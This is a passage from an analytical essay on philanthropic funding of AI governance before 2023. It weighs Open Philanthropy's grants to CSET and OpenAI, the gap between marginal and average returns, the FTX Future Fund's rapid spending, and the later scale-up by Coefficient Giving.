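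The grants were also not independent of each other, because nearly all 37 depended on AI becoming important to governments fairly soon. If it had not, the seminars, scholarships and research centres would all have looked wasteful. Open Philanthropy was in effect making one large bet on timing, as well as many small bets on people and institutions, and the bet on timing succeeded.

### Luck, and judging a decision by its result

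It is hard to say how much credit the funder deserves for the timing. It had taken the possibility of rapid progress seriously since 2016, when most policy funders had not, so the result was not pure luck. But it did not predict the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, when CSET's first grant still had 14 months to run. If the surge of interest had come in 2026, CSET would have needed more funding before most politicians cared about its subject, and people today might call the founding grant premature, as staff had feared.

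OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT makes credit even harder to assign. The launch sharply increased demand for the people Open Philanthropy had trained, but OpenAI was also a grantee, and its board was supposed to make it more careful. Anyone who counts the sudden demand for CSET's advice as a success of the early grants should also ask whether the OpenAI grant helped, even slightly, to bring forward the events that made the advice urgent.

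The OpenAI grant also shows how much a verdict depends on when we give it, even though Open Philanthropy's reasoning in 2017 stays the same. In 2018 the grant looked like an expensive way to buy influence over a small laboratory. At the end of 2022 it looked farsighted, because the funder had picked, five years in advance, the company that transformed the subject, and someone from Open Philanthropy's network sat on the board. In December 2023 it looked like a failure. If OpenAI's staff had accepted Altman's removal, people might now call it the most important AI governance grant anyone had made.

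*Outcome bias* is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, and *hindsight bias* is the habit of believing, once we know the result, that we would have expected it. The way to avoid both is to ask what the funder could have known at the time. By that standard, Open Philanthropy's forecast that OpenAI would matter was very good, but its plan for keeping its influence there was weak, and this would be true even if Altman had never come back.

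The successes should also be judged by what the funder could reasonably have expected. When Open Philanthropy chose Matheny, it could reasonably expect CSET to hire senior staff quickly, but not that he would be appointed to the White House two years later or that the government would decide to restrict chip exports in 2022. An evaluator should give full credit for the hiring and only partial credit for the other two outcomes.

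### Why the average does not give the value of the next dollar

Even if CSET was excellent, and Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants as a whole did far more good per dollar than its funding bar required, it would not follow that Open Philanthropy should have spent more. That depends on the *marginal* return, meaning what the next dollar would have achieved, which can be very different from the average return on past grants.

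In an invented example, a funder has made three grants and is considering a fourth, for a second research centre. It requires at least 15 units of benefit per $1 million.

| Grant | Cost | Benefit (units) | Units per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research centre | $50 million | 5,000 | 100 |
| Fellowships | $10 million | 600 | 60 |
| Seminars | $5 million | 100 | 20 |
| **The three together** | **$65 million** | **5,700** | **88** |
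| Second research centre | $50 million | 500 | 10 |
| **All four** | **$115 million** | **6,200** | **54** |

The three grants average 88 units per $1 million, almost six times the bar. A second centre would produce only 500 units for the next $50 million, because the best director and the best analysts already work at the first centre, and officials who read the first centre's reports would gain little from another set. That is 10 units per $1 million, which is below the bar, so the funder should refuse it. A funder that relied on the average of the three grants would expect about 4,400 units.

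If the funder pays for it anyway, the average for all four grants is still 54, more than three times the bar, because the first success was so large. An evaluator who checked only the average would approve the whole programme and miss the $50 million mistake.

The next dollar can also achieve more than the average dollar. Suppose a centre spends $4 million a year on its director, databases and offices, and $250,000 on each of 20 analysts, who each produce ten units of output. It produces 200 units for $9 million, or about 22 per $1 million. One more analyst would add ten units for $250,000, or 40 per $1 million, because the databases already exist. A modest average can therefore be a poor reason to stop funding a centre that has just paid its starting costs. For the same reason, CSET's cost per report is a weak guide to whether it should have had more money.

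Which of these cases describes AI policy before 2023 depends on how many good people and projects Open Philanthropy had left to fund. CSET's success doesn't show how many there were. Better evidence would come from the grants that barely cleared the funding bar and the proposals that barely missed it, since extra money would have gone to proposals like these. A researcher with access to the funder's files could follow up the 20 proposals on either side of the bar, much as Horizon could with its narrowly accepted and rejected finalists. If the proposals just above the bar did well, and the rejected applicants found no other money and gave up, the bar was too high. If the proposals just above the bar achieved little, a larger budget would have funded more projects like them.

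## Whether more money could have been used well before 2023

Open Philanthropy's grants database lists only the proposals it funded, so outsiders cannot look up the ones it narrowly rejected. But they can see roughly how much it spent on AI governance each year, and what happened when another funder, and later Open Philanthropy itself, spent much faster.

### Spending by year

Good Ventures' *Grants Database* gives the date, amount and topic of each award, but it files policy research and technical research together under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so the grants have to be sorted to get a yearly total for governance. Muehlhauser's list in Open Philanthropy's 2020 account covers 2015 to 2020 and includes rough governance shares. The table counts the grants on his list and adds up the governance money in the best-documented ones. For 2021 and 2022, it adds up grants that were plainly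 for AI policy work or research on AI's effects.

| Year | Grants on the 2020 list | Over 90% governance | Governance money in the best-documented grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 0 | up to $0.4 million |
| 2016 | 4 | 1 | no large grant |
| 2017 | 6 | 3 | $10.8–27.3 million, nearly all OpenAI |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 | $0.4–4.7 million |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | $49.5–55 million, all CSET |
| 2020 | 17 | 14 | $0.4 million, GovAI alone |
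| 2021 | after the list | after the list | $49.5 million, nearly all CSET |
| 2022 | after the list | after the list | $27.3 million |

The 2020 figure is much too low, because it leaves out 16 of that year's 17 grants. The 2022 figure leaves out $2 million for the research group Epoch AI and Horizon's $11.8 million start-up grant, which may belong to 2023. Including both would bring the 2022 figure to about $41 million.

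Apart from CSET's, no documented award between 2018 and 2021 provided more than about $4.3 million for governance. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for research on AI trends and their effects, $4.8 million to CNAS, $2.7 million to Rethink Priorities and $2 million to the Wilson Center. It made all four grants by July, before ChatGPT's release, and all four recipients already existed in 2019. The 2020 list also includes the long-established CSIS, Stanford, RAND and World Economic Forum. This is the best evidence that Open Philanthropy could have spent more sooner, but it is much weaker evidence that the money would have done good, because nobody has published an account of what most of these grants achieved.

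*Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to yearly giving for AI risk as a whole, including technical research, from 2015 to 2021. Giving rose by about $9.3 million a year in 2020 dollars, but with only seven data points the analysis could not rule out that there was no trend. Because a fitted line of this kind passes through the average of its data, the forecast of $105 million for 2025 implies average giving of about $31 million a year. CSET's founding grant alone equalled nearly two years of average giving.

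So spending did not rise steadily towards a budget but jumped when a large opportunity appeared.

### Whether there was another Matheny

Open Philanthropy thought in 2019 that nobody else combined Matheny's qualities to the same degree. Later, when he was running RAND, it gave RAND $2.5 million to spend at his discretion, and he put part of the money into technology policy training. Its decision to back him again at a different institution suggests that people like him were rare, though it is also easier to trust someone you have already backed.

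CSET's history is evidence on the other side, since it kept its funding and grew after Murdick replaced Matheny. A centre may need somebody of Matheny's standing to recruit its first staff and get its first meetings, but it can evidently manage without him afterwards. More people had Murdick's experience than Matheny's. But several of the obvious candidates already worked at CSET, so a rival centre in Washington would have had to hire them away or choose from people CSET had passed over.

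Mercer and Dannreuther were far less senior than Matheny, but they built CLTR in London on about $4 million, and Open Philanthropy did not fund them until 2024. So before 2023 there were founders who could use a few million dollars well, and Open Philanthropy missed at least one pair of them for several years. There is no public evidence of another founder who could have used $55 million.

### Staff and an audience

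CSET filled its posts quickly, so a second centre of the same size could probably have found competent analysts of technology and security. It would have struggled to find 50 people who already worked on catastrophic risk. GovAI's fellowship drew far fewer applicants before ChatGPT than after.

Whether the second centre could have found enough staff therefore depends on its purpose. A general centre could have hired enough people but would have repeated much of CSET's work. A centre devoted to accidents and loss of control would have filled a gap that CSET left, but it would have had to train much of its staff, which takes years whatever the budget.

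Officials were also selective about the advice they wanted. Before 2023 they wanted advice on China, chips and military technology, but the British government did not take up CLTR's low-cost proposals for tracking and testing AI systems until ChatGPT made the subject urgent. A centre on catastrophic risk would probably have had a small audience in 2020. Its supporters can fairly reply that analysts should learn the subject before officials take an interest in it. If so, the centre would have needed a donor willing to pay for several years of reports that few people read.

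Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that there were many more concrete opportunities than in the recent past, partly because AI progress had increased both the number of qualified researchers interested in safety and the political appetite for advocacy. If so, a larger budget in 2019 could not have funded all of these opportunities, because some did not yet exist.

### The FTX Future Fund as a test

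One funder, the Future Fund, tried to spend quickly before ChatGPT. It opened in late February 2022, and *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) describes its first four months. Nick Beckstead, who had made grants at Open Philanthropy, set out to test methods other than the ones used there.

The most unusual method was regranting, in which outsiders were given a budget and their recommendations were normally approved after a check for possible harm. The FTX Future Fund invited 21 part-time grantmakers in *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), and the programme soon had more than 100. The fund also ran an open call for three weeks, and its staff chose some grants themselves.

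| Method | Grants | Amount | AI grants | AI amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| **Total** | **262** | **$132 million** | **76** | **$20 million** |

By August 2022 the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. That is a rate of roughly $75 million a year, close to the $80 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk in 2021. A new funder could therefore find many more recipients for AI money in 2022 than Open Philanthropy was supporting alone.

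Only one of the AI grants that Beckstead and colleagues described was plainly for policy: $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists for a researcher and an assistant to spend three years on AI policy and the immigration of skilled workers. The others paid for technical research, courses for students, prizes, a survey of AI researchers and an AI research assistant. If good policy projects had been waiting for money, we might expect such an eager fund to have found more of them. But its grantmakers came largely from the effective altruism community, where policy experience was scarce, so they may not have known where to look.

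The open call is more informative about founders. The fund had hoped that a list of ideas and an easy application form would lead people from the technology industry to start new projects. Few did, and most of the promising applications came from people already in the field. A reader called Locke_USA objected that three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job to develop a fundable plan. This is a good objection, and it applies even more strongly to a senior official who would have to leave the government to found an institute. The call shows that announcing money quickly does not produce such founders, though a patient search might still have worked.

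Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The fund preferred projects that started small and grew once they had results, so even a donor looking for bold ideas would have hesitated over a proposal to open a think tank with $55 million.

Speed helped in funding individuals. One of the outside grantmakers read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student, and recommended paying him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved a $175,000 grant within 24 hours, before he had to answer a law firm's offer. A slower funder might have lost him, and could likewise lose a student choosing between AI policy and a commercial job.

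The fund planned to review its grants in the autumn and try recruiting founders directly. One reader, Parker Whitfill, suggested approving some borderline proposals at random and comparing the results years later with those of the rejected applicants. FTX collapsed in November, and nobody seems to have made the comparison.

The collapse also hurt grantees. Many had to return donations made after 11 August, three months before the bankruptcy filing, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. A group that had used such a grant to hire an analyst could owe back money it had already promised in salary. Several small funders started the next year, but *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts the combined 2023 commitments of four of them at $8.5 million to $9.7 million, some of which may not have been new money. The Future Fund had given about 14 times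 as much in four months. Rapid growth funded by one donor can leave a field worse off than slower growth would have, if that donor's money disappears before the new groups find other donors.

### How much grantmakers' time mattered

The Future Fund's figures also show that staff time constrains small grants much more than large ones. The grants its staff chose averaged about $2.9 million, and those the outsiders chose averaged about $185,000. If both kinds take about as long to check, a funder short of staff should make the large ones first.

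A shortage of staff can therefore explain why Open Philanthropy made only two governance grants in 2019 and 17 in 2020. It does not easily explain why there was no second grant as big as CSET's, since such a grant would have moved more money per hour of work than almost anything else. It could do so only if staff lacked the time to find a founder and persuade them to start. Coefficient Giving now treats creating missing organisations as part of its grantmakers' job. If Muehlhauser had had several colleagues doing that in 2018, they might have found a founder.

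In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy reported that in two years it had more than doubled its staff, to about 110, and nearly doubled its annual giving, to more than $750 million across all its causes. Giving per employee fell slightly. We would expect staff and giving to grow together if a shortage of staff had limited spending, but also if the funder had decided to spend more and hired people to do it.

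Coefficient Giving's procedures were slow partly by choice. It says that it has since shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its funding bar. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Recently, it approved a grant 12 days after the first conversation, giving the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman $10 million to help set up an AI safety institute.

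Some of those steps were presumably unnecessary in 2019 too. But quick approval suits a funder that knows what it wants, and Muehlhauser often did not know. Careful investigation was also his main protection against paying for something harmful. It is too early to tell whether the fast grants of 2026 were good.

### The scale-up since 2024

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI in 2024 and is on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The 2025 total was more than three times the $105 million that *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* had projected for that year. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is almost three times the grant that founded CSET.

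These totals cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work", and Coefficient Giving gives no separate figure for policy. Some of the work is still relevant to policy, because its examples include the renewal for Epoch AI, which produces public data that officials use. Research of this kind would have counted as AI governance in his 2020 list. By Berger's count, only about $50 million went to technical safety research in 2024, so most of that year's $168 million went to other things. Some of it may have gone to think tanks, but these totals don't show how fast spending on policy has grown.

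Outside counts don't settle the matter. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* found only $63.6 million in AI safety grants for 2024 in Open Philanthropy's public database, but it used a narrower definition of AI safety and dates from January 2025, when some of the year's grants had probably not yet been listed. The yearly figures for 2015 to 2022 have the same weakness to a lesser degree, since they also omit any grant missing from the public records.

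A funder that can commit $1 billion in 2026 could not necessarily have committed far more in 2019, because much of the new money pays for things that nobody could have bought then. Technical researchers now need expensive computing power to study powerful models, and grantees need higher salaries to compete with AI companies. Resolution is new, and Epoch began only in 2022. Some of the people now founding and staffing these groups entered the field through earlier grants, so the scale-up is partly a result of the earlier, smaller spending. Even if the $1 billion is well spent on alignment, we would learn little from that about how many good policy analysts were available in 2019.

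Coefficient Giving says it was particularly proud of cases in the scale-up where its staff encouraged grantees to bring it bigger plans. Its examples are Epoch, which is roughly tripling its capacity, and Redwood Research, a technical laboratory that will receive more than $70 million over two years. Groups may therefore ask for less than they could use, perhaps because they guess what a funder will approve. If grantees did the same before 2023, their modest requests are poor evidence that they could not have used more money.

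### What the funder has admitted

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving repeated Berger's admission that it had been slow to fund technical safety work after advances in AI made that work more valuable. It was glad that another donor, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been funding some such research.

It made no such admission about policy there or in its 2026 account of the scale-up. In 2025 it discussed policy groups mainly as organisations that needed a wider range of donors. In 2026 the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking praised Muehlhauser and two colleagues for "prescient" work on these problems "well before the rest of the world caught up". Muehlhauser came closest to an admission in 2021, when he complained about the shortage of good governance grants, but he described the shortage as a difficulty rather than a mistake.

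A funder's silence is weak evidence that it has nothing to regret. But the admission about technical work does not apply to the years before 2023, because it concerns a change in AI systems that had mostly not happened by then.

### What could have started sooner

No grantee from before 2023 seems to have said publicly that Open Philanthropy held it back by refusing it more money, but people who depend on a funder have good reason not to say so. The grants database is little help, because its closest equivalent to a refusal is the exit grant, a last payment that gives a group time to find other support. Open Philanthropy made an exit grant of $1.87 million to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, but only after 2022. Organisations that began late, or received Open Philanthropy's money late, are better evidence.

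| Project | What earlier funding would have bought | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technology policy fellowship | three more classes, in 2019, 2020 and 2021 | $9 million |
| CNAS's work on AI governance | the 2022 grant, two years earlier | $4.8 million |
| CLTR | as much again as its known donors gave | $4.2 million |
| A data group like Epoch | the 2022 founding grant, two years earlier | $2 million |
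| **Total** | | **$20 million** |

The choices are a matter of judgement. An earlier fellowship would have needed Zwetsloot to be free to run it. In 2020 Muehlhauser was already praising data-based studies of AI's likely development, so a group like Epoch would have met a need he recognised. The entry for CLTR is based on the assumption that CLTR could have hired twice as many people without losing its access to officials.

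The $20 million is less than a fifth of what CSET received. Doubling it to allow for projects that outsiders never heard about gives $40 million, which is still less than CSET's founding grant. Anyone who thinks Open Philanthropy should have spent $100 million more on policy before 2023 needs to name another institution that could have used most of it. The most likely candidate is a centre on accidents and loss of control, but its supporters would need to say who could have led it in 2019.
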